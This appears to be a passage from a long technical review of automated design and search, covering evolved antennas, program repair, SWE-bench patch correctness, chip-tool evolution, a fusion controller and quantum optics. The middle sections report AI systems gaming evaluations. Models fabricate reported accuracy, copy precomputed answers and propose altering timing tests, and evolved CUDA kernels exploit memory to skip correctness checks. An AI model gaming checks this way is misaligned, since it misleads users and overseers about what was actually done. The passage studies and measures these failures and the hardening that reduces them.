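They describe the agreement between simulated and measured signals as good, and show it as curves without giving a percentage. Both designs work, but two working amplifiers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The amplifiers are also circuit boards with separately packaged transistors and squares 1.8 mm wide, so they are weak evidence of how accurately a factory could reproduce a much smaller pattern on a chip. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, by Karahan, Liu and colleagues, extends learned design to chips at far higher frequencies, where wavelengths are shorter and the same error in a dimension matters more.

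Other designs have also been built and tested. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports a related amplifier whose measured output stayed within about 7% of 25 watts across its frequency range. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes three patterned surfaces for controlling radio waves that were designed with a neural network and then fabricated. They included an absorber whose performance the researchers confirmed by experiment.

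When a pixelated circuit does not perform as predicted, it is hard to find out why. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, compare the patterns to QR codes and test whether a language model can help engineers understand them. On 13 layouts, eight of them found by an evolutionary algorithm, the model closely predicted the shape of the simulated response but placed its features about 16% too low in frequency. An engineer could correct a consistent shift like this, but uncorrected it would be about 430 MHz at 2.7 GHz, more than twice the width of the band the Doherty amplifiers were designed to cover.

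### Which physics transfers well

Passive metal structures such as the combiner perform much as simulated once built. The equations for electric and magnetic fields are known very accurately, and in these structures doubling the input doubles the output. The remaining errors come mainly from the calculation, the material data and the dimensions of the finished part. Designers can allow for errors in the dimensions, as they had to with NASA's evolved spacecraft antenna.

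Friction transfers badly because it depends on the surfaces, dust and wear. A limb either grips or slips, so a small error in the simulated friction can change the whole movement. Slow mechanical movement can still transfer almost perfectly, as the tetrahedron's did, when the simulated contact with the floor happens to be accurate enough. Sensors and motors fall in between. The Khepera's behaviour transferred well once the researchers had measured the noise, but they doubted that such measurement would remain practical for robots in more complicated surroundings.

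Unclocked circuits on digital chips are among the hardest designs to simulate accurately. Whitley and colleagues explain that simulators usually leave out small manufacturing differences, such as variations in the chemical treatment of the silicon or the thickness of the copper tracks, even though the effects of these differences on an unclocked circuit can combine unpredictably. Measuring one chip accurately would not solve the problem, because the next chip has different imperfections.

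This ranking is tentative because the projects also differed in how they used their simulators. Zhou and colleagues checked their designs in a second, more accurate simulator before building them. Their search also aimed for a fixed target, so once a combiner was predicted to meet it, further simulator errors in the design's favour could raise its score very little. Lipson and Pollack rewarded every extra centimetre of travel, so their search could keep raising scores by exploiting unrealistic friction for as long as it ran. Some of the difference between the amplifiers and the robots may therefore come from the scoring function. An engineer who needs a robot to cover 30 cm could test this by rewarding distance only up to 30 cm, then printing several of the designs that reach 30 cm in simulation.

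## Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Two amplifiers and three robots are too few to show how often a high-scoring design is wrong. Researchers have better counts for software because a search can easily produce hundreds of candidate programs, and anyone can rerun them on new tests. In the studies below, the share of passing programs that failed a closer check ranges from under 10% to over 90%.

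### How GenProg repairs a program

Automated program repair starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. A repair system edits the code until every test passes. Programmers call the resulting edit a patch.

GenProg, an early and much-studied system, looks for patches with an evolutionary algorithm. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how it works:

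1. It runs the tests and notes which parts of the program run during the failing ones, then concentrates its changes there.
2. It generates random patches. Each one deletes code or copies code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and scores the patch by a weighted count of the tests passed.
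4. It picks the parents of the next round at random, favouring higher scores, and combines and alters them. It stops when a patch passes every test or the time runs out.

A patch is scored only on the tests, so it can destroy a feature that no test uses without lowering its score.

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, including the software that runs PHP and Python programs.

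### What the accepted patches did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the 414 patches behind that result and checked whether each one fixed its bug:

| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one of the tests it had supposedly passed | 304 | 73% |
| Passed all the tests but was wrong | 105 | 25% |
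| Correct | 5 | 1% |

The five correct patches fixed two of the 105 bugs. Two related systems did little better. Of the patches that actually passed their tests, 4 of RSRepair's 44 and 3 of AE's 27 were correct.

The 304 failures in the first row went undetected because the test scripts were faulty. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished with an exit code of 0, which usually means there was no error, so a patch could pass even if the image it produced was wrong or missing. PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy of PHP that it was testing. A patch could therefore crash the script, or make it report success after a failed test, and GenProg would accept the patch either way.

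The libtiff scripts were weak tests, while the PHP patches tampered with the evaluator by changing the software that scored them. GenProg made its edits at random and had no information about how the scoring worked, much like the program in the collection by Lehman and colleagues that deleted the files of correct answers.

The 105 patches in the second row are more troubling because they passed the tests. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program or making it return early. One bug in libtiff was in a check for numbers too large for the computer to store, which sometimes rejected valid files. The tests included a valid file that the check wrongly rejected, but no file that it should reject. GenProg's patch passed by removing the check, which reopened an old security hole that could let an attacker run code on the victim's computer.

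Qi and colleagues built a much simpler system called Kali, which can only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's evolutionary search contributed. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. In an earlier experiment, programmers needed less effort to maintain GenProg's patches than human-written ones. Qi and colleagues find this less surprising given that most of GenProg's patches delete code.

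They also repaired the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and reran GenProg. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests to expose those too, it produced no patches. The better tests ruled out the wrong patches but did not help GenProg find correct ones.

This has two likely causes. The first is that GenProg can only delete and copy code, and many correct patches need something new. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have produced only three of them. The second is that the score gave the search very little guidance. Most of the bugs caused just one test to fail, so no patch could score higher than the unpatched program without passing that test. Thompson's first attempt at scoring his tone detector failed for a similar reason.

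Long and Rinard examined two more expressive patch-generation systems in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) and found that wrong patches that pass the tests outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude. Enlarging the search space added correct patches, but a system that accepts an early passing patch sometimes fixed fewer bugs because it was more likely to find a wrong patch first.

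### Tests kept out of the search

Qi and colleagues had to judge patches to large programs one at a time. Smith and colleagues used small programs that already had two independent sets of tests. They collected 998 buggy versions of six homework assignments from a beginners' programming course. One assignment was to find the median of three numbers. The instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignment's requirements, and software generated most of the second set by analysing a correct solution.

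They gave GenProg the instructor's tests, six to nine per assignment, and withheld the generated tests. Of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, GenProg patched 466 so that they passed them all. The median patch passed only 75% of the withheld tests, and the mean was 68.7%. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, since the patch fits the examples it was built on better than it fits new ones.

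Patches overfitted more when GenProg had only some of the instructor's tests. They also did worse when Smith and colleagues used the generated tests to guide the search and the instructor's tests to check the patches, perhaps because the generated tests followed the structure of one solution. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the repair tools were as likely to break an unseen test as to fix one.

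The students had also used the instructor's tests, since they could submit a program as often as they liked and learned after each submission how many tests it passed. Their final programs overfitted too, and neither repair tool overfitted significantly less. The comparison favors the tools, because the students were beginners and their programs were only about 13 to 24 lines long. But it does show that people, like search programs, can overfit to a limited set of tests.

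### Repairs by language models

Most of the recent counts come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a problem description and a copy of the code, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three systems. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed in their fix. When the researchers ran all of the projects' tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

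The researchers then had a language model write tests on which the patch and the developers' fix would behave differently. The model succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%, including 45 of the 68 that had already failed. Because a patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be correct, the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

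If the sample is representative, an estimate for the whole set follows:

(22/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11%

The 23 patches failed the developers' tests but did not show up in the comparison. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%, so uncertainty about what the software should do affects the estimate more than the sample size does.

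One of the wrong patches closely resembles GenProg's patches. SymPy, a mathematics library, failed to create certain points because a check wrongly classified their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The developers corrected the check. The language model's patch switched it off in the mode where the problem had appeared, so SymPy would accept coordinates that really were imaginary, an error the benchmark had no test for.

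In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected counts from 33 studies. The table combines some of these counts with the results above.

| Patches that passed | Further check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| 110 by GenProg | Expert analysis and new tests | 105 (95%) |
| 1,988 by PraPR, another non-AI-agent repair system | Researchers' labels | 1,905 (96%) |
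| 877 by three language-model systems | All of the project's tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tests withheld from the model | 50 (21.8%) |
| 176 by GPT-4o | Tests withheld from the model | 58 (33.0%) |
| 11,041 submitted to SWE-bench Verified | Strengthened tests | 2,184 (19.8%) |

Wu, Feng and colleagues warn against pooling such figures, because the studies chose their patches and defined failure differently. But the gap between the first two rows and the rest is too large to come only from differences in method. Language models are trained on a great deal of human-written code, so their patches probably tend to resemble real fixes, a tendency that GenProg's random edits lack.

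In the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the patches first had to pass tests written by another AI system, because programmers who report a new bug rarely supply a test for it. The models then revised their patches in response to the results. With Claude, the number of passing patches rose from 229 to 251, and the number of those that failed the withheld tests rose from 50 to 64. With GPT-4o, passing patches rose from 176 to 198 and failures from 58 to 71. Wrong patches therefore made up 14 of Claude's net increase of 22 and 13 of GPT-4o's. Patches that passed on the first attempt were much more reliable than those gained through revision.

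### Tests that are too strict

A good patch can also fail a test. The study in the last row of the table strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' own fixes as a guide. Inspection of the results showed that 53 of the 500 tasks now had tests that depended on how the developers wrote their fix. The study revised or removed these tests before counting the 2,184 failures, but some of those failures may still be valid patches that work differently.

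The original benchmark has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write such tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject other solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Errors can also come from the software that reads the test results. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an audit in which fixing that software alone changed the verdict on 79 patches.

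People do not always agree on which patches are correct either. In another study, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 of the patches.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by language models and 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had already adopted. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that they would reject about half of the language models' patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

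This rate is higher than the one Wang and colleagues found, but it measures something different. It includes patches that failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and also patches that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models also couldn't respond to the reviewers' comments, which human developers normally can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so current models may do better.

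In engineering terms, the benchmark's tests verify a patch, while the maintainers come closer to validating it because they know what the project needs, including requirements that no test covers.

### Fast code that skipped the work

When a search optimises a program for speed, the scoring function rewards short running times, and the fastest program is one that does no work. Only the correctness check prevents such a program from scoring well, so if the check misses it, a false success can look like a spectacular one.

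In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with an evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Standard kernels have been tuned for years, so gains this large deserved the suspicion Feldt had of his perfect aircraft landings. Programmers who tried the published kernels soon found that one was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana AI acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

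A loophole like this can arise when a test computes the correct answer, releases the memory that holds it, and then gives the candidate the same memory for its output. A kernel that does nothing will then appear to return the correct answer almost instantly. This is tampering with the evaluator, because the kernel gets its answer from the test itself. Clearing the memory before the kernel runs would expose the problem, but adding test inputs would not, because the correct answer to each new input would also be left in memory.

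### How often agents exploit a test

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often language models use exploits, which the CUDA Engineer episode does not show. Thaman gave 13 models tasks in data processing, log analysis, file reconstruction and speeding up code. The models could run programs and read and write files. As in many public benchmarks, they could also access scoring scripts and other revealing files. Every task could be solved honestly. A separate program checked the answers, and Thaman identified exploits from a log of every command.

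In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, and report its accuracy. The checking script confirmed only that the report contained three numbers and that a file for the classifier existed. The model read the script, made up three believable numbers and saved an empty file. In another task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain entries. It found a file that already listed them and copied the list.

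The share of runs in which a model exploited the evaluation ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For most models, the rate was highest, or close to it, on tasks that involved speeding up code, where o3 reached 14.5%. In one run, a model proposed in its written reasoning to improve the reported speed-up by changing the number of repetitions in a timing test, which it called "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm."

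These percentages are not rates of wrong answers, so they cannot be compared directly with the counts for repaired programs. The list o3 copied was correct, but a person relying on the result would still be misled, because the program that was supposed to search the log would not exist when the next log arrived.

Thaman also compared two models that share the same design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, exploited the evaluation in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which then learned by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap appeared in all four types of task. Training that rewards high scores could plausibly encourage exploits, but the models' later training differed in other ways too, and they are only one pair.

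Models exploited the evaluation more often when the tasks were harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the same loopholes open. The median length of a legitimate solution rose from 12 steps to 23. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be meaningful by itself, but none of the 13 models exploited the evaluation less often. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on difficult ones.

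Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the scoring files, limiting what the models could read, randomising intermediate results, checking each step and rejecting badly formed output. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could do most of the tasks without exploits. The remaining 0.8% is a lower bound, because Thaman searched the logs using rules that cover only certain kinds of exploit.

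Protecting the test script from tampering would have stopped the PHP patches that interfered with it, but not the libtiff patch that deleted a security check, because that patch passed the tests without tampering with them. Catching that fault required a new test. An engineer who sees a suspicious score therefore has to find out which of the two problems caused it.

### Rewriting the tools that design chips

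Agents have also begun to rewrite chip-design software. In *VPR-Evolve* (Wu, Jafri and colleagues, 2026), language models edited an open-source program that chooses which cells of an FPGA a circuit will use and how to wire them together. Each edited version had to compile and then complete a full run on the target circuit. Its score combined the circuit's longest signal delay, the length of the wiring and the program's running time.

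The program makes many random choices, so its results depend on a starting number called a seed. The search scored each version on five seeds. The researchers then ran the final version on 100 seeds, which shows how well the five had represented its usual performance:

| Circuit | Delay on 5 seeds (ns) | Delay on 100 seeds (ns) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LU8 | 72.60 | 73.24 | +0.9% |
| bgm | 19.87 | 19.96 | +0.5% |
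| sv2 | 12.77 | 13.05 | +2.2% |
| LU32 | 72.60 | 75.03 | +3.3% |
| mcml | 46.84 | 46.81 | −0.1% |

Four of the five circuits were slower on the larger set of seeds than on the five seeds used in the search. The search had partly selected versions that happened to do well on those five seeds. For LU32, the improvement over the original program shrank from 4.2% to 0.8%. The edited versions still had a better combined score than the original on all five circuits, so the improvements were real but smaller than they first appeared.

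The study's most impressive figure is for the circuit mcml, on which the edited program took 79.3% less time than the original. But on most seeds the original failed to wire this circuit at all and ran until it reached a limit of 3,000 seconds. An ordinary tuning program, which changed only the settings and not the code, cut the time almost as much, to 461 seconds compared with 451 for the edited program.

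Wu, Jafri and colleagues also tried each edited version, which had been tailored to one circuit, on the other circuits. The edited versions beat the original program in 17 of the 19 completed trials and did worse in two. This is encouraging, but a chip designer would still need to test a version before using it on another circuit.

A chip design passes through several stages, and a gain at one stage may be lost at a later one. *GoalEvolve* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change that speeds up signals after the parts are in place but crowds the wiring, so that the finished layout is slower. A search that scored the design only after placing the parts would keep the change. The paper's own system avoids this problem by scoring the finished layout, which takes longer. Neither project made physical chips from its layouts. Engineers can often check separately that a layout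 still performs the intended logic by using formal checking, which relies on mathematical proof instead of test runs.

### How far these rates apply to physical products

The percentages themselves do not apply to brackets or antennas. Even within software, they range from 7.8% to 96%, depending on the search, the tests and how "wrong" is defined.

The failures do arise in the same way in mechanical design. A structural optimiser removes material that carries no load in any of its test cases, just as GenProg removed code that no test used. The blade-shaped bracket, which bent when somebody leaned on the pump from the side, is the mechanical equivalent of the deleted security check. A part optimised for only one or two loads is likely to be weak in other directions.

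A few tests may reveal more about how a physical part will behave in untested conditions than they would for a program. A bracket that sags 0.40 mm under 200 newtons will usually sag about 0.41 mm under 205. A program can handle the number 200 correctly and crash on 205, without its behaviour on 200 giving any warning. This suggests that weak tests would cause fewer false successes among physical parts than among programs, except near thresholds such as buckling, where a slightly larger load has a very different effect.

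Simulation, however, adds another source of error. Tests of a repaired program run the program itself, so the counts above don't include errors from the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real behavior. A bracket scored in a simulator is exposed to that gap as well as to any weakness in the tests.

Tampering is a risk mainly where the designs are programs. An agent that writes code to draw a part, runs the simulator itself and can access the results files has the same opportunities to tamper as the models in Thaman's experiment. The benchmark's rates are a reasonable warning about such agents, although none of its tasks involved designing a physical object.

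An engineer could use Smith and colleagues' method to measure how often winning designs for a particular problem fail under conditions the search didn't use. For example, she could choose a dozen realistic loads, evolve a hundred brackets using six of them, and count how many of the winning brackets fail under the other six.

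## Unexpected designs in spacecraft, fusion and optics

GenProg's patches and the kernels that skipped their computations seemed to work until further tests showed otherwise. Other automated designs looked wrong or impossible but turned out to be sound. NASA launched an evolved antenna that resembles a bent paper clip, and a search program produced a quantum state that its author had ruled out. A controller for a fusion experiment is harder to classify because it worked on the real machine, but the physicists then asked the team not to use it again.

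### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across, which were to study the Earth's magnetic surroundings for three months. Each satellite had one antenna on top and one underneath. The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University won the contract to design them by conventional methods, while Jason Lohn's group at NASA's Ames Research Center independently evolved an alternative. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements:

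- The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at 7,209.125 MHz.
- Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from the satellite's axis. Gain compares the signal in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions, and at 0 dBic the two are equal.
- Its standing wave ratio had to be below 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving. The ratio measures how much of the signal bounces back at the junction between cable and antenna. At 1.2 just under 1% of the power bounces back, and at 1.5 it is 4%.
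- It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit into a cylinder 15.24 cm (6 inches) wide and high.

It is hard to build one small antenna that covers such a wide range of directions at two well-separated frequencies. Lohn and colleagues decided in advance that theirs would have four identical wire arms, each turned 90° from the next. The search designed one arm, and the program copied it to make the other three.

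They used two evolutionary algorithms. One described an arm as a short program, in which a "forward" command added a piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and a "rotate" command changed the direction of the next piece. The program could branch, which made the arm branch too. The other algorithm described an arm as a list of the coordinates of the wire's bends, with 12 numbers for an arm of four segments, and could not produce branches.

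The branching algorithm looked for the lowest value of

F = vswr × gain × outlier

- *vswr* is the product of the two standing wave ratios, after an adjustment to each. An improvement counts three times as much while the ratio is above 1.15 (transmitting) or 1.25 (receiving), and it stops counting below 1.1.
- *gain* is 1 + 0.1 × the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic, added up over about 800 directions.
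- *outlier* is 1 + 0.1 × the number of directions in which the gain is below 0.01 dBic.

The best possible score, F, is therefore 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21. If the gain dropped to −0.5 dBic in ten directions, the second and third terms would both double and F would rise to 4.84. An antenna that met all the targets could not improve its score. As with the Doherty amplifiers, exploiting simulator errors would therefore have gained little once the search had found a good design, though an error could still have made a poor design appear to meet the targets.

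The score also allowed for errors in two other ways. Its target was 0.5 dBic rather than the required 0, in case the simulator overestimated the gain. The program also simulated each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and counted only the worst result, so a design that worked only when made perfectly would score badly. Lohn and colleagues found that antennas evolved with these random errors also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

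The non-branching algorithm used a simpler score, which summed the squares of all gain shortfalls below 3 dBic at the two frequencies and ignored the standing wave ratio.

The satellite's body was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, too large to simulate thousands of times, so the search modelled it as an infinite metal plate. Lohn and colleagues then simulated the finished designs again on a plate with the size and shape of the satellite's top. They built the best antenna from each algorithm and tested the branching one at the Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. They describe this antenna as fully compliant with the requirements, although its measured standing wave ratio was slightly too high. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the ratio would be within the limit once the mismatch was corrected.

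### The comparison with the contractor's antenna

The contractor produced a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound in a spiral. It did not strictly meet the gain requirement between 40° and 80°. But the mission's managers accepted it because it came closer to their separate "desired" specification, which called for more gain towards the side, rising to 4 dBic at 90°.

In a 2004 entry for an award for human-competitive results, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that their evolved antenna met the mission requirements and the contractor's antenna, a helix, did not. This is correct for the written requirements, but it makes the helix sound worse than its customer considered it. The group's chapter from the same year, *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, calls the two evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix. However, in *Computer-Automated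 Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) say that both evolved antennas outperformed the helix.

The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit, and the group estimated that the first prototype took three person-months to design and make, compared with five for the helix. Linden had been evolving wire antennas since the 1990s, so a team new to the method would probably have taken longer. The antenna's branching arms were hard to make accurately without automatic machines for bending and soldering wire.

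### A new orbit and a new antenna

The first evolved antenna was already in flight qualification, the testing NASA requires before hardware may fly, when the launch arrangement changed. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the satellites would now enter a much lower orbit, so the antennas also had to provide at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's signal, in all directions within 40° of the axis.

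The first antenna could not do this, as its gain fell off steeply within 20° of the axis. The original score ignored these directions, just as GenProg's tests did not cover the code it deleted, but the main cause was the encoding. It allowed only antennas with four identical arms, whose signals cancel along the axis, so no scoring function could have led the search to a suitable design.

The group therefore switched to a single arm, and ruled out branches because they had been so difficult to make. They also rewrote two of the three terms in the score. The new gain term gave each direction a penalty:

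- no penalty, if the gain reached the target;
- target − gain, if the gain was between the target and a lower limit;
- (target − limit) + 3 × (limit − gain), if it was below the limit.

For angles up to 80° the target was 2 dBic and the limit was 0 dBic, so a gain of −1 dBic received a penalty of 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 points. The program then weighted each penalty by angle, so that a shortfall near the axis, where the mission could tolerate a weak signal, counted about a tenth as much as one between 40° and 80°. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so an antenna that was stronger on one side would have produced a signal that rose and fell with each turn. A new third term therefore measured how much the gain varied around the axis.

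Within a month of the change, the group had evolved, built and tested new antennas. A chamber test at Goddard confirmed that the chosen design met the new requirements. According to a NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the mission approved the design, and flight-qualified copies went onto the satellites. They launched on 22 March 2006, carrying the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

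Linden and colleagues also compared pairs of antennas on a full-size model of a satellite. Two helices had an efficiency of 38%, a helix with an evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. These measured figures do not depend on the simulator, but they do not compare solutions to the same problem, because the contractor had tuned the helix for strong signals towards the side. The plots published with the figures are also labelled as showing a different evolved antenna from the one that flew. NASA flew both types, and if each satellite carried one of each, the 80% figure is the closest to what the mission used.

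Lohn and colleagues wrote that expert designers would probably not have produced the first antenna's "organic-looking" shape. Nobody needed to explain the shape to approve it, because engineers could test in the chamber whether the antenna met its requirements. When the group later evolved an antenna element for a NASA communications satellite, they again built it, and laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation.

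### A fusion controller that strained the machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber used in fusion power research. Its magnetic fields hold a plasma, which is a very hot, electrically charged gas. Without constant correction, the plasma drifts into the wall, which cools the plasma and can damage the chamber. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years on a control system that estimated the plasma's shape from sensor readings and adjusted each magnetic coil with a separate controller. Researchers at DeepMind worked with them to replace this system with one neural network, which reads the sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

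In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained the network by trial and error in a simulator. The reward rose as the plasma's current, position and shape came closer to their targets. The simulator included delays and noise in the equipment, and the researchers varied properties of the plasma they could not know exactly. They ended a training run whenever the plasma entered conditions the simulator modelled badly, or exceeded an operating limit such as the maximum current in a coil. The network then ran on the real tokamak without further training. In one experiment lasting about a second, its typical error was 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current, well within the goals of 2 cm and 5 kiloamperes.

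Martin Riedmiller, who led the DeepMind team, described an earlier, more awkward success on the podcast TalkRL. The first controller to work on the real machine kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists. But it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, and using them this way put a lot of mechanical strain on the tokamak. An engineer would have left those coils alone to avoid the strain, but nothing in the learning program accounted for it. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they were afraid that it would eventually break the machine. The team added a constraint, and the program found another way to control the plasma.

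This failure came from the objective, which did not include wear on the machine, and not from the model, since the strategy worked in reality. The test conditions were arguably too narrow as well, because two seconds of operation would not reveal damage that might take hundreds of experiments to appear. Thompson could safely load any string of bits into his chip because no configuration could damage it, whereas a real test on a tokamak can harm the equipment and still count as a success.

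The episode is a problem for one of the project's principles. Degrave and colleagues write that "a well-designed reward function will be minimally specified", because this leaves the learning program free to find its own solution. Riedmiller also values this freedom, and says the strange strategy gave the physicists a new insight. But a short description of the goal is safe only if everything that must not happen along the way is also listed. The training method had a place for such a list in the limits that ended a run, but the limit on the strain was missing until somebody saw the coils in use.

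The account rests on Riedmiller's memory alone, and he doesn't say which coils were involved or how great the strain was. The physicists judged the strain to be dangerous, but nothing broke. Some details have changed in retelling. Dharna and colleagues write that the team took the coils away from the controller altogether, whereas Riedmiller says only that the controller was no longer allowed to use them "in that way". They also attribute to Riedmiller a remark about reinforcement learning exploiting everything it can, but in the transcript the interviewer says this.

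### A quantum state with one dimension too many

In March 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student of the physicist Anton Zeilinger, left a program running to design experiments with entangled photons. Entangled photons share a joint state, so measuring one tells you about the other. The dimension of the entanglement is the number of linked alternatives. In Krenn's example, a pair is entangled in three dimensions if both photons can be red, both green or both blue.

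Krenn described the search to Dharna and colleagues. The program had information on what each optical component in the laboratory does to a photon's state. It assembled components at random, calculated the state that would come out and reported the result if all the photons were entangled as strongly as possible. It also added each useful arrangement to its stock of components, so that later designs could use it as a single part.

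Krenn let the program use two crystals that turn laser light into pairs of photons, and expected each crystal to supply one pair. Each pair had three alternatives, so the four photons together would have at most 3 × 3 = 9 alternatives. A week later, he found that the program had produced a state with 10.

The extra dimension came from a possibility Krenn had not counted. In the program's arrangement, either crystal could produce all the photons while the other produced none. The paths of the light overlapped so well that nothing about the photons showed which crystal they had come from. In quantum mechanics, indistinguishable alternatives combine into a single state.

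A simpler arrangement shows why this creates entanglement. Suppose that one crystal can make only red pairs and another only green pairs, and that the photons from the first pass through the second and leave along the same paths as its own. If one pair comes out and nothing else records where it was made, its state is

(red, red + green, green) / √2

Neither crystal makes entangled photons by itself, but the state is entangled because the colours always match and neither colour is settled before a measurement. Which crystal the photons came from is another property that can be entangled, so the product of the two pairs' dimensions is no longer a limit. Krenn's account explains why nine was not the maximum, though it does not list the ten alternatives.

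At first the result must have looked as suspicious as Feldt's perfect aircraft landings. Krenn and Zeilinger discussed the 10-dimensional state for several days and recognised the principle from an experiment that Leonard Mandel's group had published in 1991. Krenn had not known about the experiment, and nobody had connected it with this type of entanglement. The effect was therefore real rather than an artefact of the simulator, and the program had found a new use for it.

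Once Krenn and his colleagues understood the principle, they could design further experiments by hand. They described it in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016), though Krenn says none of the authors invented the theoretical idea. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reported a laboratory demonstration. This confirms the principle, but the experiment did not build the four-photon arrangement that the program found in 2014.

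The work also led to a connection with graph theory, the mathematics of dots joined by lines. The researchers counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. In an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, they found that these are the numbers of ways to sort all the lines between an even number of dots into sets, where each set touches every dot exactly once. Four dots, for example, have six lines between them, and there is only one way to sort these into three such sets. In the physical version, each dot is a path that a photon can take, and each line is a crystal that can send a pair of photons along two of these paths. A set that touches every dot once is one way for every path to receive a photon.

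Krenn's group now uses such graphs to search for new experiments. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes one result. In entanglement swapping, two photons that have never interacted become entangled. Zeilinger and colleagues proposed the standard method in 1993. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used the newer software to look for the best way to do it, and got a simpler arrangement that looked nothing like the standard one. Krenn was sure it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and confirmed that it did.

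### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Krenn has since applied his approach to a much larger kind of experiment, the gravitational-wave detector. The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves by sending laser light along two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; journal version 2025) describes a search for better detector layouts.

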